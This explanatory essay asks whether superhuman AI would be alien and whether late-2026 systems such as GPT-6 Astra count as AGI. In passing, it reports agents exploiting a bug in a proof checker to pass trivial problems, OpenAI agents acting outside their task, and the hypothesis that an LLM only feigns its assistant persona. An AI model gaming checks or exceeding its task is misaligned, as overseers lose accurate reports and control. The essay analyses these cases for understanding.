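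The number of years also depends on how fast the inputs grow. By Genewein and colleagues' estimates, computing power per dollar takes 49 years to grow roughly 400-million-fold, while effective compute now grows that much in less than nine years. Chess programs also benefited from better algorithms, so their full increase was larger, and matching it would probably take more than nine years. AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the time again, and AI Impacts acknowledges that past crossing times would then be a poor guide.

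Because a general-purpose system's abilities are uneven, it may never go through a period of being just above human level. Chess programs had been ahead of the best human player for eleven years by the time a Go program caught up with the best human at Go.

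## Would an intelligence beyond ours look alien?

An intelligence beyond ours could look alien or quite familiar, depending on how people built it, what it learned from and how it existed. A high level of intelligence doesn't determine any of these.

Writers also mean different things by "alien". In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish strange abilities, strange goals, ideas that people were unlikely to have but can follow once they hear them, and concepts that people can't form at all. Five meanings are useful for comparing machines with people. A machine could be alien in its inner workings, mistakes, abilities, goals or form of existence.

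| | An early chess program | A simulated human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Inner workings | Lists sequences of moves and scores each one | Like ours |
| Mistakes | Gives away pieces to push a certain loss beyond the last move it examines | Like ours, but sooner |
| Abilities with no human counterpart | None | None, apart from speed |
| Goals | Checkmate and nothing else | A person's |
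| Form of existence | Its owner can copy or pause it | Its owner can copy or pause it |

The chess program is much stranger than the simulated brain, even though a decent club player could beat the program. The simulated brain would be superhuman in speed but could still have human feelings such as homesickness. The last row is the same for both because it applies to all software, regardless of ability.

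### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman invited scholars to describe the "space of possible minds", in which human minds are one region. *Conscious exotica* (RealClearBooks, 2020), an excerpt from a 2016 essay by Murray Shanahan, adds the minds of chimpanzees, crows and octopuses, of creatures that may have evolved on other planets or could have evolved on Earth but didn't, and of machines. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as software and concludes that there are infinitely many. Shanahan (2018) writes in *The Space of Possible Minds* that the interesting task is to find some principled structure in this variety.

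Yudkowsky used the same idea in 2008 to warn about AI. *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* describes a map of possible minds on which all humans fit in a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much. Around the dot is a region of minds that may be far smarter than we are but would still be "people as we understand people". Beyond that region are the minds such people might grow into, and beyond those are all other possible minds. Two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which share the molecular machine that supplies their cells with energy.

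The map lies within a larger space of processes that find good solutions, whether or not they count as minds. Yudkowsky puts natural selection near the bottom of this space, below people. It is weak and very strange, since it works by mutation and death, without foresight. He suggests that AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, may not be recognisable as a mind either, because it couldn't identify itself in a mirror. The strangest processes in this space are therefore not all among the most capable.

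He argues that if a trillion bits are enough to specify a mind, there are about 2 to the power of a trillion possible designs, so a claim that all of them do something has that many chances to be false. People who predict what "an AI" will do usually imagine what they would do in its place, which is a guess based only on human minds.

The large number of possible AIs is a good reason to distrust claims about all of them, but it doesn't show that any particular AI will be strange. Nearly every possible string of a thousand letters is gibberish, yet a page from a library book is almost always readable, because nobody writes books by choosing letters at random. Predicting whether an AI will be strange requires knowing how builders choose among the possible designs.

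### Minds made from human text

LLMs are far from random choices among possible intelligences, because they learn by predicting what people write. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, whose work Pierucci and colleagues summarise, propose that this first stage of training teaches an LLM to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If so, people can describe the assistant's beliefs and goals in roughly the terms they use for one another.

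A superintelligence that resembled us would be a break with the past. *Behaviourism's Revenge* observes that for most of AI's history the most impressive machines succeeded by being unlike people. Deep Blue, for instance, relied on a brute-force search that nobody could imitate. Yudkowsky wrote when such machines were the leading examples, before anyone could reply that AI trained on human text might resemble us.

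Marks and colleagues also discuss the "Shoggoth" view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. In this view, the underlying LLM has goals of its own and only acts the part of the assistant. They say its psychology could be "alien or inscrutable", but they offer this as a hypothesis to test. It is hard to tell from an LLM's conversation which of the two accounts is right, because an LLM that acted the part well would give the same answers as a sincere assistant.

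Further training may also move a system away from its human origins. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process, so nobody can assume that it extends human principles to new situations as a person would. Enough training on very hard objectives can teach a model to bend thoughts that sound well-intentioned to serve the objective. Genewein and colleagues expect developers who run short of human text to rely more on simulations and on learning by trial and error. The reply based on human text is therefore strongest for the LLMs of a few years ago and weakens as the share of such training grows.

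Two incidents from 2026 give mixed evidence about goals. In one, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of their training. Pachocki presents this as a failure to generalise. The behaviour is still partly familiar, since people also keep to the letter of one rule while breaking the spirit of the rest.

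The other incident looks even more human. Researchers had a group of agents prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference, according to Genewein and colleagues. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents then denounced the cheating to their peers, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Nobody had assigned them this role. The simplest explanation is that their training text contains many stories about cheats and whistleblowers. The episode therefore supports the view that such systems reproduce human patterns of behaviour, but it doesn't show that they have human motives.

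*Bounded Alignment* (2025) predicts that AGI agents will be much harder to understand than animals. We know roughly why a spider spins a web or a tiger stalks its prey, and we understand other people even better because we share their biology. An AGI needn't share any of that biology. But the comparison leaves out language. Unlike a spider, an LLM can explain its plans, and in dozens of languages. Its explanations may be false, but that is a different problem from having no idea what it is doing.

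### Superhuman play with strange weaknesses

On 29 December 2016, an unknown player called Master joined a Go server where many professionals train. Google Arts & Culture recounts that Master won sixty games in seven days, many of them against world champions, with moves that often seemed wild. Master turned out to be a new version of AlphaGo. Its results made its strength clear even though its style was unfamiliar.

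Programs that play at this level can also lose in ways that a professional would not. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. By 2023 their attacker was winning more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well in the ordinary sense. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo failed to defend until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Members of the group later tested three kinds of defence, including extra training on such positions, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

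KataGo's skill is therefore not simply a greater amount of human skill, since a person who has been warned about the ring can see it on the board. But the attack also exploited the chance to practise endlessly against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats, whereas a human champion who lost this way would be on guard in the next game. People have blind spots too, as magic tricks show, and nobody has been able to search for a champion's by playing millions of games against the same person without that person learning from them.

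The best evidence about unfamiliar ideas comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looks for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't. The researchers searched the network's internal activity for patterns that helped explain its choice of moves. They discarded patterns that human games could account for or that another program couldn't learn from examples. They used the remaining concepts to make puzzles for four top grandmasters. The players tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and then did better on a new set that used the same concepts.

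*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) calls these concepts "alien, but learnable", and argues that people will need new words for machine concepts. The experiment is better evidence that the concepts are alien than that such concepts are learnable in general. It tested only four players, and the researchers had already discarded whatever was hard to teach. If AlphaZero also has concepts that no grandmaster could learn, this method would not have found them.

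### Do different systems represent the world alike?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation, which works like a set of coordinates. Inputs that the network treats as similar end up close together. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, reported that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly place the same inputs close together. They proposed that capable networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learned from. If so, a machine far more intelligent than us might still divide up the world the way other good learners do.

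One of their measures counts shared neighbours. Researchers take a set of images with captions. For each pair, they find the ten images that the vision model places nearest to the image and the ten captions that the language model places nearest to the caption. The score is

overlap = average number of shared neighbours ÷ 10

If both models put the dog on the beach next to the dog in the park, that counts as one shared neighbour. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would score about 1% (10 ÷ 1,023) by chance.

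Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that other measures give higher scores by chance when models are larger. Wider networks use more numbers to represent each input, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated models. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer one gives 768 chances to find a good match by luck. The team corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and measuring how similar the models looked when the pairs no longer matched.

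They applied this correction to 204 combinations of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between the language model's ability and a global measure, which compares all the similarities at once, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly match in which things they place next to each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

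Two replies followed within the year. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) joins all the inputs into a single tree by the shortest possible links, and finds that this global structure is increasingly similar across models too. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates that about 88% of the links that two models share in such trees connect an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local result.

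Shi and colleagues also doubt the correction. On one family of language models, it turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a strongly negative one (−0.85), and they could predict the drop from each model alone. This suggests that the drop is an artefact of correcting for the choice of the best of many layers. When they fixed the layers in advance and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the global trend kept its sign. They regard global convergence as an open question, which seems right. Agreement about neighbours has held up better, although the size of the overlap depends on the test. The overlap collapses when researchers use many more images but still count only ten neighbours, at least partly because matching the ten nearest of 100,000 images is much harder than matching the ten nearest of 1,024.

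None of this shows that the models resemble people. They were all trained on photographs people chose to take and sentences people chose to write, so their similarity to one another could come simply from that shared human source. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures don't by themselves establish a shared representation of reality. Two networks could also converge on a distinction that no person has ever made. A direct test needs human data, and *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains share the representation that models are approaching, larger models should match brain recordings better.

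LLMs behave like people in some ways and unlike them in others. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that LLMs, like people, are more likely to accept a bad argument when its conclusion is believable, such as "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers". In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues trained an LLM further on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Their model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did, and its representations became more similar to human brain activity. But Centaur can imitate human choices without having human limits. Jeffrey Bowers and other critics pointed out in reply that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test on which people manage about seven.

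AI systems make some mistakes that humans don't. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, even though the rule is equally easy to apply in both cases. OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 did much better but kept a milder form of the same bias, as one would expect of a system first trained to predict text.

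### Concepts that people can't form

Pierucci and colleagues ask whether an LLM could be stranger than AlphaZero by using distinctions that no human concept adequately captures. They call these xeno-representations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls untranslatable machine concepts "alien concepts" and points out that explaining networks in human terms depends on there being few important alien concepts.

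One of Pierucci and colleagues' arguments is mathematical. People can put all finite descriptions in a numbered list, but an infinite set of internal states has more properties than any such list can hold, so most of those properties have no description. The mathematics is correct, but it shows very little about LLMs, because a real computer has a finite number of states and a long enough list could describe any property of them. The argument would also apply to an idealised human brain, yet nobody concludes that people are alien to themselves. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use indescribable properties.

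The structures researchers have found inside LLMs so far are often recognisable. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to work out which day comes four days after Friday. Other researchers found a single direction in a model's activity that controls whether it refuses requests. But researchers found these structures partly because they were looking for them. Most methods start from a human label, such as "refusal" or "truth", and search for a match, so they are bound to find the familiar parts first.

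Researchers can study a representation even when they have no label for it. They can train one network to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anything missing from the reconstruction was lost in translating the activity into words and back. The missing part wouldn't necessarily be alien, since nobody can reconstruct a friend's face from a paragraph about it either, and faces are familiar. Pierucci and colleagues therefore propose studying a representation's effects before its meaning. Researchers could establish when it is active and what changes when they remove it, even if they never find a word for it.

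### Copying, pausing and merging

Digital minds differ from us most clearly in how they exist. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that grow with computing power: faster thought, faster communication, a much larger working memory, the ability to move between computers, perfect copying, and the direct sharing of experience.

Copying an AI goes further than human reproduction because it duplicates memories as well as design. An owner can train a specialist once, start a thousand copies when there is work for them and halt them afterwards without losing anything. Copies can also share experience, which is stranger still. A network learns through small adjustments to its internal numbers. If a thousand identical copies each learn from a different case, their owner can average the adjustments and apply the result to every copy, so that each benefits from all thousand cases. This works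 only when the copies are alike, so a mixed group would have to exchange recordings or messages instead.

Genewein and colleagues think these advantages could lead to "quite alien" evolutionary pressures. Our ancestors had one body each, and what they learned died with them unless they taught it to others. Long childhoods and a fear of death make sense under those conditions. A system with a recent backup loses little when its computer fails, and its copies need no childhood. The designs that multiply would presumably be those that owners want more of or, if AI systems ever control their own copying, those that are best at obtaining computing power.

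Genewein and colleagues speculate that the resulting societies could take several forms. One, which they compare to the Borg in *Star Trek*, is a vast collective of nearly identical members that share everything they learn. Another is a market of very diverse specialists. A third, from a 2012 paper by Marcus Hutter, is a virtual world whose inhabitants care about the physical one mainly as a source of computers.

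An intelligence that exists differently from us could also think differently. People take in and communicate information more slowly than their brains process it. Neil Lawrence argues, as Genewein and colleagues report, that this bottleneck forces us to build compact models of the world and of each other, because we have to guess most of what we can't be told. A machine that can exchange data at enormous speed has less need to summarise, so it might form different abstractions from ours, or fewer. LLMs are evidence against a stronger version of this argument, that only a mind with this bottleneck would form abstractions like ours. They don't have the bottleneck, but training on human writing seems to have given them many of our abstractions.

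### The abstraction barrier

Inheriting human abstractions may also limit AI systems. Genewein and colleagues describe co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis of an "abstraction barrier", under which systems trained mainly on human writing may be confined to concepts people already have. They could recombine these concepts faster than anyone and remember more of them, but they couldn't discover one as basic as force or causality from raw data. Lerchner reasons that computation only manipulates symbols, and that something with experience of the physical world must first connect those symbols to it.

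The supporting thought experiment imagines a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with scientific knowledge only from before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model would derive general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, gravitation or electromagnetism to build on. They are probably right, but the comparison with human intelligence is unfair, because no person in 1650 could have done it either. Humans needed many generations of scientists with telescopes and laboratories, and the imagined model has neither the time nor the instruments.

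AlphaZero is a counterexample to the broad claim that machines can't form new concepts. It formed chess concepts that grandmasters lacked, by computation alone and without human games. But chess comes with its symbols and winning conditions already defined, so AlphaZero never had to get from the physical world to symbols, which is the step Lerchner's argument concerns. The narrower claim, that machines can't form new concepts about physical reality, remains open.

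If the barrier is real, the first superintelligence built from LLMs would be less alien than many people expect. It would think with our concepts, only faster and in greater numbers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that groups of such systems might still get far beyond AGI, and that systems that learn by acting in the world might get past the barrier. Testing new ideas about the physical world would then take as long as the chemistry and machinery involved required. A system that got past the barrier this way would also rely less on human text, so it would have more opportunity to become alien.

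### Could people recognise it?

Morris and colleagues do allow for a system at their Superhuman level to perform tasks that are different in kind from anything people can do. Their examples are decoding thoughts from brain signals, making high-quality predictions from huge quantities of data, and communicating with animals. They don't require any of these abilities, and the examples are less alien than they sound. People already make forecasts and can tell a frightened dog from a playful one, and researchers with computers have begun to decode words from brain scans.

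Human percentiles are of little use for grading abilities that no human has. If no person can hold a conversation with a whale, a machine that understands one whale call in a hundred and a machine that understands every call both outperform 100% of humans, so percentiles can't distinguish between them.

*Generalising from Self-Produced Data* (2025) warns that new knowledge from an AI would probably count as an error on a test with a human answer key. Master would have lost points for its wild moves on a Go exam that rewarded agreement with professionals. The warning doesn't apply where people can check a result without knowing how to produce it. For example, people could see that Master won its games, and a computer can check a proof, but there is no similar way to check whether a policy is wise or a novel is good.

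Genewein and colleagues consider measuring general superhuman intelligence an unsolved problem. They suggest that AI systems could compete against one another, set each other problems, or work towards an open-ended goal such as scientific progress. But discoveries come too rarely to give quick feedback, and the agents at the simulated conference showed how an automated checker can end up rewarding a trick. Competition can also mislead, since no one could have predicted from KataGo's results against ordinary opponents that an amateur could beat it with a ring of stones. Pachocki expects that as AI surpasses people in more respects, it will become harder to say exactly how capable it is.

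*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) describes a pluralist view on which different intelligences may be so alien to each other that nobody can rank them, even in principle, or understand another kind as a whole. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) is more moderate. It compares human and artificial intelligence to separate planets that are alike in many ways and distinct in others, neither of which has to be the centre. The pluralist view goes too far if it rules out all comparison, because two intelligences with nothing else in common could still play the same board game, and one could win every time.

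People would be able to recognise an ASI as most writers define it, even if its internal workings were utterly strange, because it has to outperform them at virtually everything they care about. They could more easily miss an intelligence that was remarkable at something else. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that people have often underestimated animals, children and groups whose intelligence took an unfamiliar form. Pierucci and colleagues open with the example of Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which scientists study an ocean that seems to think. The scientists can catalogue the elaborate structures it produces but never explain them. An ocean like that would fail any test that requires answering questions, and it would not even count as an AGI under a definition based on human tasks.

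## Have today's systems reached AGI?

The AI systems of late 2026 are AGIs under the loosest definitions but not under the strictest. Several definitions in between require comparisons with people that are missing or incomplete, so it is not yet clear whether the systems meet them. Some disputes about whether AGI has arrived are therefore factual, and better tests could settle them. In other disputes, both sides agree on what the systems can do and disagree only about whether that is enough to count as AGI.

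### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He didn't say which definition he meant. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting how people would use the term as well as making a claim about the models.

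Jensen Huang was blunter, writing on X three days after the launch that AGI had arrived. He was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and made the chips that trained Astra. This financial interest doesn't make the claim false, but Huang had also been inconsistent. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he had already made the claim in March. Later, on an earnings call, he described the milestone as senseless and said that AGI had arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot. AGI "for certain tasks" is close to a contradiction, since generality distinguishes AGI from narrow AI.

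Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

### Which tests Astra has taken

On 10 September the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra with the tests of general intelligence proposed since Turing and found that none of these tests is generally accepted. Astra did very well on some recent benchmarks, including FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, where it scored 97.6%. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer, 57.2% on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam when it could use tools, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

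Those percentages show that Astra has a broad range of abilities, but without a human baseline they don't show how it compares with people. Astra can also lay out a circuit board, build a 3D scene of a city and draft a tax return, according to Axios's account of OpenAI's demonstrations.

Other proposed tests have not been settled. For Turing's conversation test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain, the AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. A newer model would probably do as well, but that is an inference. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which Astra could not attempt without a robot.

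The AGI Society also warns against adding together what different systems can do. OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations within days of the AGI claims, but an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra only put it into a form that a computer could check. If one model passes half of a set of tests and another passes the other half, neither has passed them all. A company could combine the two in a product that sends each task to the right model, and it would be reasonable to assess that product as one system. But the product would have to be built first, and it may fail at jobs that need both sets of abilities at once.

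### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

In his reply to Huang, Marcus referred to ten tasks from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage say that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, two need an expert, and four push the limits of the most proficient people. The grouping below follows the order of their list.

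| Whose ability | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
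| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. At those odds, Brundage needs at least a 91% chance of success to break even on average. A panel of judges will decide, and each task may use about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The successes can't come from ten completely separate systems, but the rules allow some tailoring to each task.

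A system that could do every task on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do would pass six, and would need two of the last four to reach eight. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The list would indeed be too hard as a requirement for AGI, because almost nobody who is generally intelligent could write a Pulitzer-calibre book. But Marcus and Brundage say only that eight passes would be strong evidence of generality. They don't say that a system with six lacks it, so the list can't be used to refute a claim that AGI has arrived.

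The 2026 results are most relevant to mathematics. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that translating proofs is achievable, although the bet requires success on all twenty papers, drawn from different areas. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The judges have not yet ruled on the films, novels and obituaries.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a set of abstract turn-based games that come without instructions. A player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The benchmark therefore addresses a common complaint about AI tests, that models' training data already included the answers or something very like them.

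The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game in the benchmark when it came out, while leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra from six months later. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's November scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, gives the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

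| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The two setups differ mainly in what the model retains between requests. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's internal reasoning and condenses long histories. This difference affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Its standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting, while its adapted score was at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off.

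People who play these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapted setup seems closer to the conditions they played under. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard setup, which also gives a fair comparison between companies. Both scores are informative, but the model that scored 99.9% had more help from its software than ARC Prize would like an AGI to need.

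ARC Prize also compared how efficiently people and Astra learned. It had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This is probably stricter than the median of everyone who tried, because it leaves out those who failed. On the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

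This is the best evidence that current systems can handle something new. But ARC Prize warned when it launched the benchmark that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated in September that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted by the Australian Computer Society, says the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency rather than all of human intelligence. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is meant to be general.

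### Paid work

Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI as defined in the company's charter. That definition requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so the relevant evidence is how well AI does jobs.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. Its score is the share of projects on which judges consider the AI's result at least as good as the human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), which introduced the index, reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted the AGI claims.

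A score of 41.3% is closer to the level of a professional than it looks. If a second freelancer of exactly equal skill did the same projects, and judges called a share *t* of the comparisons ties, that freelancer would score

(1 + t) ÷ 2

A system equal to the people it competes with would score 50% with no ties and 60% with 20% ties. Fable 5.2 is therefore somewhat below that level, and Astra is far below it. The charter also sets a higher standard than the index, because it requires a system to outperform people, not just tie with them.

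Neither model meets the charter's standard on this evidence, but freelance projects are only one part of paid work. EconoTimes noted in late October 2026 that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own benchmark of professional tasks. That leaves open whether the model meets OpenAI's own definition. The dispute is mostly about facts. If AI had taken on a broad sample of jobs and the results were public, people who accept the charter's definition would disagree mainly about what "most" means.

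### The case that AGI is already here

Under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, AGI arrived with the LLMs of 2023. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas has since described language as an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains access to an open-ended range of others. But language and reasoning can be separate in people, since someone who loses language through brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs have no such separation, and that they can now use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

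The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues set a higher standard in a 2026 comment for *Nature* and conclude that LLMs meet it. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Since no individual can do all of these, they argue, nobody should demand it of a machine. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises the evidence they rely on as three tiers:

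1. Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did actual humans.
2. Expert level: gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
3. Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues believe that leading LLMs had reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because hardly any people reach it.

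Chen and colleagues' comparison of LLMs with individual people is persuasive against anyone who demands perfection. LLMs invent facts, but people also have false memories and defend them confidently. LLMs rarely act unless someone asks them to, but neither did the Oracle of Delphi, and Chen and colleagues think a source of accurate answers would still be intelligent. They are less careful about which tasks count. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story points out that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. They could fix this inconsistency by limiting the definition to tasks that don't involve movement, as most other writers do.

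Another commenter, David Duffy, compares LLMs to patients with Korsakoff syndrome, who have trouble forming new memories. Nobody denies that these patients have general intelligence. The comparison is a good reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition excludes any system without long-term memory, but it is weaker against definitions based on the ability to work, since most jobs depend on memory.

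The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from good answers alone. He argues that a large enough look-up table could contain a good answer to everything that anyone might type, yet have no intelligence. He accepts that such a table would be bigger than the visible universe, but his point is about the concept of intelligence. Maudlin concludes that good answers are evidence of intelligence only when we have reason to think that something like human thought produced them. Further tests of Astra could not settle this disagreement, because Maudlin and Chen could agree on every answer it gives and still disagree about whether those answers show intelligence.

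### Efficient learning and originality

Joscha Bach, another of the field's pioneers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet. He said it would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. No human could satisfy that description, so it is a poor test of whether a machine matches people. Bach and Agüera y Arcas disagree about whether it matters how much text LLMs are trained on, though they presumably agree on the amount.

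Chen and colleagues say that how long a system took to learn doesn't matter, because a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who needed a single year. That is right for chess, where the skill is known in advance, but less convincing for general intelligence, because a new kind of problem may not allow ten years of practice. ARC-AGI-3 separates efficiency in earlier training from efficiency in learning new tasks. Astra needed an enormous amount of training before it saw the games, but then learned them from less experience than people did. This would count in its favor under a definition based only on how a system copes with new tasks, but not under Bach's.

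Memory raises a similar issue. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher interviewed for Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), says that some people are betting on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from experience without forgetting what it knew. ChatGPT doesn't change its underlying network in response to what a user types. Brockman told Stratechery that this is a detail as long as the system can learn from its users and adapt, even by writing notes. Astra's scores partly support him. It reached 99.9% without retraining but only 62.7% with only its own notes, so the kind of memory a system has affects what it can do.

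Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. This is an odd objection to calling Astra an AGI, because a machine that can do whatever a leading AI researcher asks, faster than he can, is well above the median adult at those tasks. The definition in Goertzel's own 2007 book didn't mention creativity. His remark is better evidence that Astra isn't an ASI.

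The fullest reply to Chen and colleagues, which came before Astra's release, is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that others have weakened it to mean high scores on benchmarks or the ability to do paid work. Their history is only partly right, because Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, the earliest known, was already about replacing people in industrial and military operations.

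Some of their evidence has also quickly become outdated. They cite studies from 2023 onwards to argue that AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical occupation, but the best score on the Remote Labor Index has since risen more than sixteenfold. They played down AI's early mathematical proofs because some of the problems were obscure, but the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis were among the most famous in mathematics.

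Their point about reliability is stronger. In one experiment, people and LLMs rated the trustworthiness of news sources under the same conditions. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. A benchmark that marks only the final answer would not detect this difference, but an employer who relied on those answers would eventually notice it. Repeating the experiment could show whether the models of late 2026 still behave this way.

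### The verdicts

A complete record of what Astra and Fable 5.2 can and can't do would settle only some of these disagreements. It would show whether the systems reach the median of ordinary or skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and how much paid work they do better than people. But Agüera y Arcas would still say that today's systems have reached AGI, Bach would still say they haven't, and Hendrycks and colleagues would still refuse to count notes as memory. The table covers each of the best systems of late 2026 separately.

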